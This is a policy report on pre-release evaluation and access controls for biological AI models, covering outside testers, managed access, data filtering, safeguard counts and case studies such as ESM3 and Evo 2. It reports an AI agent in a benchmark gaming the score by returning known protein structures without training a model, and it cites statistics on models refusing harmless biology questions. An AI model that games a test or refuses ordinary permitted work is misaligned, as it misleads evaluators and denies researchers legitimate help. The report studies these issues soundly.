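Outside testing helps if the developer cannot control it. SecureBio has published principles for its assessments, based partly on a standard it wrote with other evaluators. It chooses its own methods, discloses any funding and never accepts money that depends on the results. It asks for access to versions without safety filters, and must disclose in its public report if the access was inadequate. Developers can see the report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

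SecureBio has other rules to protect its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares scores on these with scores on the rest, since a large difference could mean that a model had seen the shared questions. It forbids companies from training on its tests and gives them only overall scores, so that they cannot tune a model to particular questions. These rules are sensible, but this is SecureBio's own description of its practice. Outsiders still depend on the developer's willingness to provide the model and enough time to test it.

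Publishing the results creates a different risk, because a detailed report could show people which model to misuse and how. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would publish partial information and give some independent experts secure access to the rest. SecureBio withholds hazardous details but states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the set of routine and hazardous tasks mentioned earlier, provides a few examples publicly and restricts access to the full set of 107.

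Secrecy can also hide a weak test. Ho and Berg found that companies left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores or who had carried out the testing. A developer can usually disclose the general capability tested, the threshold, the number of runs and the decision without revealing a dangerous design. If disclosing even these would be hazardous, an independent expert could read the full report and publish a short statement on whether it supports the decision.

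Small laboratories may have no biosecurity expert, little computing power and nobody to run the tests. Some developers also worry that testing a model for dangerous abilities will damage its reputation, and biotechnology companies may not want outsiders to see their intellectual property. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes that governments or independent evaluators provide a ready-made set of tests, and that research grants set aside money for using them. Because there are hundreds of models to consider, evaluators would also need to automate much of the work.

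This is a strong objection to expecting every group to repeat what SecureBio did for OpenAI, but a weaker one to evaluation in general, because most small groups would need only a short review and the few with worrying models could get help. Until someone pays for that help, however, a rule requiring every group to test before release would burden small laboratories more than large companies.

### When is an evaluation complete?

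Developers who promise to wait for an evaluation need to know when the wait is over. NTI is developing a minimum standard for reports, but its working group will not certify evaluations or make release decisions. Developers, journals or funders could instead agree that an evaluation is complete when all of the following are true:

- The developer has identified the exact version of the model and everything it plans to release, including the preprint, code and data.
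- It has listed the capabilities of concern that it considered, with a stand-in for each or a reason for not testing it.
- It set the thresholds, and its response to each possible result, in a dated document before testing began.
- The testers tried to get the model's best performance and showed that their test can detect the ability in another model known to have it.
- Someone outside the development team has reviewed the results.
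- The developer has written a report and recorded its decision.

A group whose model has no plausible capability of concern could explain why in the second step and skip the tests. For everyone else, the outside review should have a deadline, or a slow reviewer could hold up a paper indefinitely. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to final report. It already had a team and a set of tests, so a small laboratory without these should expect to take longer.

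The dated document also needs a rule for unclear results. The developer might promise one more round of testing and, if the results are still unclear, offer only managed access.

Outsiders may want proof that the tests took place. Chan and colleagues describe how a developer could use a cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, to show that a particular private model had achieved a stated result without revealing its weights. This still takes a great deal of computation for large biological models, and the proof would not show whether the test was a good one. For now, a signed statement from an outside reviewer would be simpler.

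A developer can complete an evaluation and still not be permitted to publish. If the enzyme group's model exceeded the upper limit, the group would have to withhold the weights. If the group then removed the viral proteins from the training data and retrained, it would have a new model and would have to run the tests again, though it could keep the same tests and thresholds.

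## What can be held back, and at what cost?

A group whose model fails its evaluation can still publish some parts of the release and withhold others, as many developers already do. Of the models that Epoch AI catalogued in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which include frontier language models, about 58 percent provide the code needed to run them, 46 percent share their training data and 23 percent have open weights.

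According to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), code describes a model's architecture and algorithms but is of little use without training data. A competent person with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

| Part of the release | What withholding it prevents | What others can still do | Can the developer take it back after release? |
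|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Readers learning what the group achieved and how | Reach the same idea independently | No |
| Details of the method | Readers copying the choices that made the model work | Try their own design from a general description | No |
| Code | People running or retraining the group's own software | Write new software from the paper | No, once someone has copied it |
| Training data | People training a similar model on the same examples | Use public data, or pay to collect their own | No, once someone has copied them |
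| Weights | People running and altering the finished model in private | Train an equivalent, if they have the method, data and computing power | No, once someone has copied them |
| Hosted access | People sending requests to the model | Use whatever else the group has published | Yes, though users keep the results they already have |

A group can publish withheld material later, so when the test results are unclear, it makes sense to release first the parts that reveal the least.

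The protection gained by withholding one component of a model depends on which others are public. If the code and data are public, others can retrain the model, so withholding the weights helps only if training is expensive. Withholding data that nobody else can obtain can offer more protection.

### An idea and a working tool

Someone who downloads a model's weights has a working tool, whereas someone who has only the preprint must find suitable data, write the software, train the model and check that it works. Withholding the weights therefore stops many people who could use the model but not build it, while withholding the preprint slows down the smaller number who could build it.

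Coding agents may be shrinking the difference. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could rebuild selected functions of three published tools. Each agent had the original training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. In some attempts it could read the full paper describing the tool, and in others only the abstract.

Claude Opus 5 did best on ProteinMPNN, the tool that proposes sequences for a given protein backbone. Its versions of the tool averaged 109.5 percent of the original's score with the full paper and 101 percent with only the abstract. All four agents did better on average with the full paper, by about 5 to 9 percentage points. On a simpler molecular design tool whose code has never been public, all four roughly matched the original from the abstract alone. None clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex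 of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on it only by returning known protein structures instead of training a model. The average attempt cost about $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

These results cover single functions, each scored on one measure, and the agents made only three attempts under each condition. The agents may also have seen ProteinMPNN's public code during training. Even so, the results suggest that cutting the methods section from a preprint would do little to protect a simple model if its training data are public. The experiment did not test what agents could do without the data, which may be the hardest part to obtain in practice. A developer with a simple model and unique data should probably worry more about the data than about the methods section. Withholding the weights of a complex model still seems to be a real obstacle for others.

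### Managed access

Instead of publishing a model or keeping it secret, a developer can let only approved people use it. Carter and Butchello wrote a framework for doing this for NTI, after studying six organisations that had adopted or considered such controls and interviewing 15 other people. The framework sorts models into four levels by their potential for misuse. At most levels, using a hosted version requires fewer checks than downloading the whole model.

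| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from a wide range of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy vectors that existing immunity does not block | Legitimate users with a reason to use the model | Identifiable, legitimate users |
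| 4, high | Learns from high-risk pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Legitimate users with a reason to use the model |

A model may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello expect fewer models at the upper two levels than at the lower two. Level 2 could still bring a large change, because it includes broad foundation models of the kind that people can now often download anonymously.

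A user would need a working email address or phone number, and a link to an institution or group with a plausible interest in such tools, to count as identifiable and legitimate. The user might also show a reason for access by joining a video call or presenting government identification, and by pointing to publications or an employer's work. If a suitable course on misuse existed, the host would check that the user had completed it, which would give prospective users a practical reason to take it. For a specific project, the host could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knew about the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers often make for a risky order.

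After approving a user, the host can watch for unusual activity, such as a sudden flood of requests, and ask the user to explain it. It can also screen requests and refuse some. Carter and Butchello admit that many of these methods are underdeveloped. The host also can't use them once a user has downloaded the model. A licence can forbid that user to share the weights, but it can't recover them after a leak. For models at levels 3 and 4, the framework therefore suggests letting approved users work with the weights on a protected system that blocks downloads.

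Organizations other than the developer can host a model. A funder could run a platform for the projects it supports, and would already know many of the users. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools. Companies and national laboratories could also host models, and one participant in NTI's project suggested that journals should support platforms for the tools they publish.

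Somebody has to pay for servers, software, legal advice and staff to check users. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or low-cost computing to developers who follow the access rules. NTI had asked government funders for similar support in *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), a presentation at the US National Academies (NASEM).

The organisations NTI studied had very different resources. A small foundation that shares biological datasets spent significant time and legal fees working out its licences. US national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and procedures for checking collaborators. But scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by the US government. One interviewee also said some researchers might be afraid to identify themselves in case their interests led to funding cuts or intimidation.

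### Do current models need it?

Writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium in September 2025, Rivera argued that managed access was "not the most appropriate control" for current biological design tools. One reason was that there was no agreement on which capabilities should trigger it. Another was the burden on university groups, which would have to build and maintain a hosted service, probably without extra money or staff. These groups also have no particular skill in vetting users, and their decisions might make access to science less equal.

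Controls reduce a model's usefulness too. Scientists often fine-tune a model on their own measurements or connect it to other software, and a hosted version may not let them do either. Some may then spend months rebuilding what the developer withheld, as happened with earlier versions of AlphaFold.

NTI's framework, published four months later, addresses part of this. Models at the lowest level would need no checks. A hosted service can let people fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, and can help scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run a downloaded model, so open models are not always easier to use. Carter and Butchello accept that common signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted applications to be assessed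 by a person rather than by automated checks.

The answer to Rivera's objection about cost works only if funders pay. Until they do, the objection holds for most university groups. The framework also doesn't settle which models need protection. It includes a list of ways to misuse eight types of tool, adapted from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established method for assigning risk levels, so two careful developers could put the same model at different levels.

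The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rivera consulted Carter for the 2025 paper and later contributed to NTI's project. Rivera also expected riskier models to appear soon and wanted US national laboratories to prepare to host them, with different levels of access for different users. They still disagree mainly about whether to start before experts have agreed on the threats.

Rivera was more willing to control sensitive data. The template for this was All of Us, a US health research programme that holds participants' genomes and medical histories. A user's institution signs an agreement, and the user takes a course, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. After that, the user describes each new project but does not have to apply for access again. A similar "passport" for biological AI models would spare researchers from proving their identity to every host.

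### Leaving hazardous data out

Developers who want to publish a model's weights can try to make the model safer by excluding hazardous material, such as the sequences of viruses that infect people, from its training data. With this approach, called data exclusion, developers don't need to run a server or check users, and scientists can still download and adapt the model. According to the AI Security Institute, developers have sometimes cited data exclusion to justify releasing weights openly.

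Filtering training data looked promising in general-purpose models. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a study with the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute in which a language model trained on filtered text did not acquire the unwanted knowledge, even after attempts to train it further. For protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that excluding data was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

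A developer can therefore exclude data to reduce what a model offers an ordinary user, but should not assume that this makes any model safe to publish. If the ability that exclusion is meant to remove would be dangerous enough to justify withholding the weights, the developer still needs to evaluate the filtered model and may need to restrict access to it. Rivera concluded in 2025 that data exclusion should not be the main safeguard.

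Leaving hazardous data out of training also makes a model less useful for science. Data linking a virus's genome to the disease it causes could help someone make a worse virus, but vaccine and drug developers need the same data. As a compromise, a developer can publish a model trained without the hazardous data and host a fuller version for approved users, roughly as the developer of ESM3 has done. The fuller version remains available for defensive work, but the developer must train and test two models and pay to host one.

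### The price of waiting

A group that delays its preprint may lose credit for the discovery, and a doctoral student on the project may lose the main result of their thesis. Withholding only the weights carries less of this risk, because the preprint still shows who had the idea first.

Withholding data or tools can make research harder to publish. Most scientific journals, and many funders, require authors to make both openly available. Several of the organisations NTI studied had to negotiate with publishers over what they could keep back. One US national laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, and its government sponsor restricted access. The laboratory found that few journals would publish results from a model that readers could not obtain.

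Those journals have a good reason for their rule, because outsiders find it hard to check a model they can't run. According to the open letter of protest, Google DeepMind did not give the code for AlphaFold 3 even to the paper's peer reviewers. Carter and Butchello treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access. They think the code alone may be enough to judge a new technique, but a reviewer who wants to test its performance will need the weights or a hosted version. Giving a few reviewers that access should be much easier than running a public service, but it would not replace the many users who find errors after an open release.

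Restrictions could also slow work on vaccines. During an outbreak, even a week spent checking grant documents could matter. A host could avoid some of this delay by approving public-health laboratories in advance.

Hosted services may also refuse legitimate work. Most evidence of this comes from general-purpose models. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models from ten developers respond to harmless and hazardous biology questions. One Anthropic model answered about 37 percent of the harmless questions in October 2026 and 57 percent in early November. In a much smaller comparison, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a technique for preparing clinical samples, while Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. One question is little evidence of how often such refusals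 happen, but it shows why researchers value models they can run themselves. A host that added similar filters to a biological AI model would need to measure how much ordinary research they blocked.

### A timetable for one laboratory

Good planning can reduce these drawbacks. Suppose the university group with the enzyme model finishes training it with three weeks of writing left on the paper. An outside evaluator has agreed to test the model, which should take about three weeks, an assumption based on the 18 days SecureBio needed for GPT-6.2 Astra.

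| Day | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The group sets its thresholds, finds a main and a backup evaluator, and plans how it would host the model | Lead scientist, with approval from a university review board |
| 0 | The group freezes the model and records the exact version | Lead scientist |
| 1–21 | The evaluator tests the model while the group finishes the paper | Evaluator |
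| 22–25 | The board compares the results with the thresholds and decides what the group may release | Review board |
| 28 | The group publishes what the board has approved | Lead scientist |
| 42 | The backup evaluator takes over if there is still no report | Review board |
| 70 | The board applies a default decision if neither evaluator has finished | Review board |

Freezing the model means making no further changes to it. If the group kept improving it during the evaluation, the results would apply to a version the group no longer planned to release.

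The evaluation delays the preprint by only one week, from day 21 to day 28, because the testing and writing overlap. If the group had finished the paper before it froze the model, the delay would have been four weeks.

The lead scientist should not make the final decision alone, because they have the most to gain from publishing quickly. The board should include someone who understands the model and a biosecurity specialist from outside the group. Few universities are likely to have such a board ready, and practice varies elsewhere. At one of the national laboratories that NTI studied, the funders generally decide which users need vetting, and the laboratory does it.

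If the model scored below 0.55, the group's lower threshold, the group would publish the preprint, code and weights together on day 28.

A score between 0.55 and 0.65 would be inconclusive. The board could let the group post the preprint on day 28, leaving out any results that pointed to a worrying use. It could hold back the weights until they had been tested again or, failing that, until managed access was in place.

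If the model scored above 0.65, the group would keep the weights private. The board would also need to look closely at the preprint, because the group trained its model on a public collection of proteins and a full description of the method might let someone else build an equivalent quickly. In that case, the board should hold back the preprint too, at least until the group has retrained the model without viral proteins and tested it again.

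The group might prefer to post the preprint on day 0 and withhold only the weights during the evaluation. That would protect its claim to the discovery but break a promise to test before publishing anything. The group could leave hazardous details out of the preprint, but on day 0 it might not know which details were hazardous.

An evaluation might also never finish, perhaps because the evaluator ran out of money or lost the only person who understood the test. Allowing the group to publish everything in that case would give it a reason to choose a slow evaluator, but a ban on publishing anything could keep a harmless enzyme tool from ever being released.

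The board can avoid both problems by deciding on the preprint and the weights separately. On day 70 it could approve a preprint without the details that would help someone rebuild the untested ability, since each week of delay puts the group's credit at greater risk. The weights would stay private, or go to a hosted service for approved users, until somebody completed the evaluation. A group with no host would have a published paper and a model nobody else could use, so it should ask its funder to pay for the backup evaluator before training begins.

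## How often do developers of biological AI evaluate or hold back?

Few developers report taking precautions like the enzyme group's. In 2025 Epoch AI expanded its database to cover more than 360 biological models. Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3 percent of these models, or roughly ten, had any safeguard against misuse.

The figure often appears elsewhere as "3 percent of 375". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it in that form but cites the same announcement, so it repeats Epoch AI's count and does not independently confirm it.

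### What counts as a safeguard

Villalobos and Atanasov used "safeguard" broadly, to include filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing dangerous requests or controlling access. A developer would count if it tested a model and then published everything, or if it checked who was using the model but tested nothing. The 3 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many developers evaluated their models before release.

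A later count by Epoch AI is more useful because it reports testing separately. It covers 1,196 models, most of them biological, released since about September 2024. A "risk assessment" in this count means a formal process before the decision to release, such as consulting biosecurity experts, and need not involve testing the model. Epoch AI published percentages, so the numbers of models calculated from them are approximate.

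| Documented precaution | Leading general-purpose models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 21 | 17 |
| Risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation before release | 19 | 9 |

Outside the leading general-purpose models, fewer than one model in 100 came with a documented evaluation. Not all of those nine are biological AI models in the strict sense. Epoch AI's examples include Google's AI Co-Scientist, a research assistant built on a general-purpose model.

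The 17 safeguarded models in the right-hand column used different methods from the general-purpose ones. Eleven used some technique after the main training run to prevent hazardous output, and six had filtered training data. Only one screened requests or results during use, which nearly all the safeguarded general-purpose models did. One would expect this of models that people download.

### How far to trust the count

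Epoch AI had a language model read the papers and record any precautions they described. Researchers then checked every biological model it had recorded as having a safeguard, but they fully reviewed only 72 prominent models. This procedure is better at removing safeguards recorded by mistake than at finding precautions the language model missed. A group that consulted its biosafety officer but didn't mention it in the paper would count as having done nothing. Epoch AI also left out about 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually.

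Epoch AI had strict rules for what counted. If a developer wrote that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, Epoch AI treated this as an opinion, not an assessment. It also had the language model record separately whether each paper acknowledged that someone could misuse the work. Comparing the two records would show how many developers saw a risk and reported doing nothing about it. Epoch AI has removed the safeguard details from the public database, but researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for them.

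Most of these models probably never needed a safeguard. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules, and many would have no plausible capability of concern. The figure of 17 in 1,174 therefore measures how rare documented precautions are, not how many developers neglected a duty.

Safeguards are more common among prominent models, but still unusual. About 25 of the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable had them. If the 72 included all the leading general-purpose models, about four of the remaining 50 had safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov also noticed in the earlier data that the most capable biological models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards than the rest.

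The two counts can't show whether practice is improving, because they covered different kinds of models. Just under 3 percent of the biological models in the earlier database had a safeguard, compared with 1.4 percent in the later one. The earlier database favoured recent models that were large, capable or influential, while the later one drew on a search of about 34,000 papers and included many obscure models, whose developers had less reason to think about misuse.

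Also, not every closed model is an example of restraint. Most models in the later database do not have open weights, but very few of these have a documented safeguard. Some developers presumably want to sell access, and some never got round to posting the files. Others may have posted weights without saying so in the paper, in which case Epoch AI's method would have missed them.

### The tools that caused most concern

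For the Global Risk Index, mentioned earlier, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools, a sample closer to the models that matter. They rated 13 of them "red", for high concern. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by one of the Index's co-authors, labels the same group "recommended action". About half of the 57 needed no immediate action.

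Chan and colleagues report that 61.5 percent of the dangerous tools were fully open-source, which works out at eight of the 13. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats this percentage, again taking it from the Index. Zakaria's slides say the Index started from 1,131 tools, while the review by Chan and colleagues says 1,107, but both give the same figure for the 57.

The scoring, rather than developers' carelessness, may partly explain why eight of the 13 tools in the red group were open. The Index's scores reflected each tool's maturity and availability as well as its capabilities. If being easy to obtain raised a tool's overall score, open tools were more likely to end up in the red group.

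A fairer test is whether tools with more potential for misuse were harder to get, as they should have been if developers were holding back their riskier work. Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between misuse potential and ease of access. A study of only 57 tools has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.36, so the Index could easily have missed a weak tendency towards caution but would probably have detected a strong one.

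Zakaria notes that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Biosecurity specialists had been publicly discussing such tools for some time by then, so the openness cannot be explained by the tools predating that discussion. However, an academic group working on enzymes or gene therapy might not have followed it.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index doesn't name the tools it assessed. The secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of the 13 most worrying tools would help people who want to cause harm choose one. But it means that outsiders can't find out whether the developers of those 13 tested anything. Someone trusted with both the Index's list and Epoch AI's safeguard data could quickly answer that question for the tools that appear in both, which would be more useful than another percentage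 for the whole field.

### ESM3

A few developers have described their precautions in detail. One is EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up that introduced the protein model ESM3 in three sizes in June 2024. It published the weights of only the smallest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. People could use the larger versions, up to 98 billion parameters, through a hosted service.

EvolutionaryScale also filtered certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the open version's training data. Its researchers checked the effect with the ProteinGym comparison described earlier. The result is good evidence that the filter worked as intended in a small model, but it is not evidence about what the larger models could do.

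The company released the open model alongside the announcement, with no visible waiting period. It kept the larger models on its servers to offer as a product, not to wait for a test result.

The team's reasons for no longer publishing its largest models are hard to separate. Several of the company's founders built ESM-2 while working at Meta, which published the weights of every size of that model in 2022. ESM-2 remains the model that others most often build on, with 58 derived models in Epoch AI's later database. By 2024 the team's models were more capable and the debate about misuse was much louder, but the team also had investors and something to sell, and any of these could explain the change.

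### Evo 2

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners posted a preprint on their model Evo 2 and released its weights, code and training data. They had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be poor at working with those genomes.

Epoch AI lists Evo 2 among the few biology-specific models whose developers reported both assessing the risks and running an evaluation before release. Here, too, the developers ran the evaluation themselves, checking that the model did poorly on the excluded viruses.

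Outsiders could check it afterwards because the weights were public. Besides the BioRiskEval tests described earlier, Chan and colleagues cite a study in which further training gave the model a modest ability to recognise immune-evading variants of one virus.

By then the Arc Institute could not recall the model. If it had given the same researchers access a month before release, it could have received their criticism in time to act on it.

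### The bacteriophage genomes

Seven months after Evo 2 came out, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues posted a preprint describing the bacteriophages they had designed with Evo and Evo 2. A journal published the work in August 2026. According to Aharony, the team made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 (just under 6 percent) worked.

The team's main precautions were to work with a virus that infects bacteria, not people, and to use models that had never been trained on human viruses. In laboratory tests of whether the method worked, some of the new genomes produced viruses that could infect and kill *E. coli*. These results can't show how the method would perform on a virus that infects people.

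The preprint was public throughout the long gap before the journal version, so the gap was not a period of restraint. If the journal's reviewers had found a detail too sensitive to print, asking the team to remove it after 11 months would have achieved very little. This is the practical reason for including preprints in any promise to wait, since most interested readers in biology no longer see a result for the first time in a journal.

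Scientists disagree about how new the genomes are. Chan and colleagues describe substantial sequence novelty in the 16 viruses, and Aharony writes that several were different enough that they might count as new species. But in a later analysis, Black and colleagues placed the viruses close to known ones.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Biologists often decide whether a phage belongs to a new species by how much of its sequence it shares with its nearest relative, so a phage can count as a new species and still be closely related to a known family. The disagreement matters more for what it implies about risk. If models produce only close relatives of known viruses, scientists can guess a good deal about a design from its relatives, and DNA suppliers have a better chance of recognising it. But a close relative of a dangerous virus may be dangerous too, and Chan and colleagues also say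 that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern.

Nobody had to settle any of this before the preprint appeared. A team planning similar work could decide beforehand how it will measure novelty and what result would make it seek advice. Otherwise it will choose the measure already knowing which one makes the paper look more impressive or more reassuring.

### Microsoft's access arrangement

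The most carefully organised example of publication restraint involved a paper rather than a model release. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues including several who work for DNA suppliers or on screening, published a paper in *Science* about the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They published the main results but left some of the data and code out of the paper because of the risk of misuse.

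Scientists who need that material can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. IBBIS keeps the files in tiers by how hazardous they are, so someone who needs only a summary of the data doesn't have to qualify for the software.

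The restriction has no fixed end, but IBBIS can release material that is no longer sensitive, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews. This addresses a problem that causes many such schemes to fail, which is that grants usually end long before requests stop.

*Science* accepted the arrangement despite its usual rules on sharing data and code. Other authors can now cite this as a precedent from a leading journal. Such a precedent might have helped the national laboratory that found few journals willing to consider its epidemic model.

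IBBIS, the data's custodian, is not entirely independent of the paper, because co-author Tessa Alexanian works there. This connection probably helped the two sides agree on terms, and IBBIS would not obviously gain anything by refusing a competent critic. But a researcher who wanted the data to challenge the paper would have to apply to an organisation connected to it. Letting applicants appeal a refusal to somebody outside IBBIS would be an easy improvement.

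Vetting applicants was also easier under this arrangement than it would be for a popular model, because relatively few people need test data on DNA screening and most of them already work in a small professional community. A protein-design model might attract thousands of users from institutions unfamiliar to reviewers. To judge whether the scheme could grow, other developers would need to know how many people apply, how long they wait and why IBBIS turns anyone down.

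### What did restraint cost?

With no concern about misuse, a company that sells access to its best model would probably still have kept the weights private, but a non-profit institute training a general model of DNA would have had little reason to throw away useful data.

| Precaution | Cost to the developer | Other benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the larger ESM3 models on a server | Fewer outside users and improvements | Income from access, and protection from competitors |
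| Filtering data for the open ESM3 model | A less useful free model | Perhaps more reason to pay for the full one |
| Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 | A model of little use to many virologists | No obvious commercial benefit |
| Placing Microsoft's data and code with IBBIS | An endowment, staff time and results that are harder to check | Credit for acting responsibly |

ESM3, in the second row, is the most awkward case. The company took a real precaution by filtering the open model, and it tested whether the filter worked. Filtering also gave customers interested in viral proteins a reason to use the paid service. That doesn't make the filter less effective, but it makes ESM3 a poor guide to what developers will do when safety and income conflict.

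Evo 2 and the IBBIS arrangement are better evidence that some developers will give something up. The Evo 2 team made its model less useful, but it did not fall behind rivals in publishing, lose credit for the work or abandon its commitment to open science. Microsoft could afford the endowment, and its researchers still got a paper in one of the world's leading journals. An academic group asked to delay a finished preprint while a rival catches up would be giving up its lead, which neither of these teams had to do.

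None of the four cases shows a developer testing a biological AI model, finding a capability of concern and withholding the model because of it, which is the situation people want a norm for. Wittmann and colleagues came closest. They found something hazardous and held part of it back, but the hazard was in data and code from a security study. The Evo 2 team decided to leave out viruses before training, when it had no finished model to withhold.

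Published cases are also a biased sample. A company that tested a model, disliked the result and dropped the project would have no reason to announce it, and neither would a developer that skipped a test. Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about the models biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. Both restraint and neglect could therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

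### Did the 2024 pledge change anything?

Some of the best-known precautions began before protein designers launched their pledge on 8 March 2024. The original Evo model, whose preprint appeared ten days earlier, had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, so Evo 2 continued the team's existing practice. Microsoft's project began in 2023, so the pledge can't be the reason it started, although Horvitz signed it. The pledge may have made it easier to persuade *Science* to accept the access arrangement, but there is no direct evidence of that.

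ESM3 came out three months after the pledge was launched. The timing is equally consistent with the pledge having had an effect and with a young company protecting its main product.

Epoch AI's later database covers models from about six months after the launch or later. About 1.4 percent of its biological models, or about 17, had a documented safeguard. That is a rough upper limit on the number of models across the field for which the pledge could have changed documented practice, and it is very unlikely that all of those developers acted because of the pledge. The effect among signatories could still have been large, because they promised to evaluate protein-design software and may have built only a small share of the models in the database.

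None of these counts separates signatories from non-signatories, but much of the data needed to compare them exists. The pledge's list of names is public, and Epoch AI records each paper's authors, organisations and date. Epoch AI will also share its safeguard data with researchers who have a good reason to see it. A researcher could check whether each paper's senior author is on the list and compare the two groups.

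Simply comparing signatories of a safety pledge with other developers would be misleading, because people who sign are probably more careful to begin with. A researcher would also need to know what signatories did before they signed. In an invented example, signatories documented evaluations for 2 percent of their models before March 2024 and 10 percent afterwards, while other developers went from 1 percent to 4 percent. Signatories improved by eight percentage points and the others by three, so a reasonable first estimate of the pledge's effect would be five points, provided that nothing else had happened to signatories alone.

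The main gap is comparable data from before the pledge. Epoch AI's later database begins after the pledge, and the earlier one covers mostly prominent models and defines safeguards differently. To fill the gap, someone would have to apply the later method to papers from, say, 2022 to early 2024. This would be tedious but not difficult, because Epoch AI has published its search terms and the instructions it gave to the language model.

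Signatories may also have released too few models for such a study. Even the simpler comparison between the two groups after the pledge would require about 110 models from signatories and as many from other developers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1.4 percent to 10 percent. Measuring the change over time would require more models. The study should also exclude models with no plausible capability of concern, since a signatory does nothing wrong by releasing a harmless model untested, and this would reduce the sample further.

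Papers alone would not be enough to tell whether the pledge changed what developers do, since signing might change what they write more than how they act. A signatory who had always thought about misuse might just start adding a paragraph on it. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between ten and 20 examples of how developers deal with biosecurity in public and sorts them by type of action, including acknowledging a risk, consulting experts, evaluating the model and publishing the results. The collection is meant as a reference for developers who want to write such statements, so it can't be used to estimate how common each action is. But a study of the pledge could use its categories to check whether signatories had moved from acknowledging risks to testing for them.

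The most direct approach would be to ask the signatories. There were 186 by April 2025, few enough for one person to contact them all. For each model released since signing, a researcher could ask when it was evaluated, if at all, and when the preprint and weights became available. Signatories who had done nothing would be less likely to reply, so the results would make the pledge look more effective than it was. If they still showed that few signatories had tested before publishing, it would be hard to argue that the pledge had worked.

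## How have earlier voluntary restraints fared?

Scientists and AI companies have promised restraint before, and some of their promises have a longer record than the protein designers' pledge. Six are useful comparisons, three from biology and three from AI. The relevant facts about each are how many people had to agree, who could see a breach, what would end the restraint, whether it held and what replaced it. A restraint can hold without making anyone safer, so whether people complied and whether it helped are separate questions.

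### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some feared that this work might accidentally create a new infection or spread a cause of cancer. On 26 July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other American scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before starting work with DNA from animals, but did not ask them to halt it.

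The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. Berg and colleagues called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss both. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to form a committee to oversee experiments on the risks and write guidelines. They admitted that the harm was potential, not demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Several of them used the new technique themselves, so they were giving up the same experiments they asked their rivals to give up.

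The meeting took place seven months later at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The 155 participants included 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. Nearly everyone agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories contained it properly.

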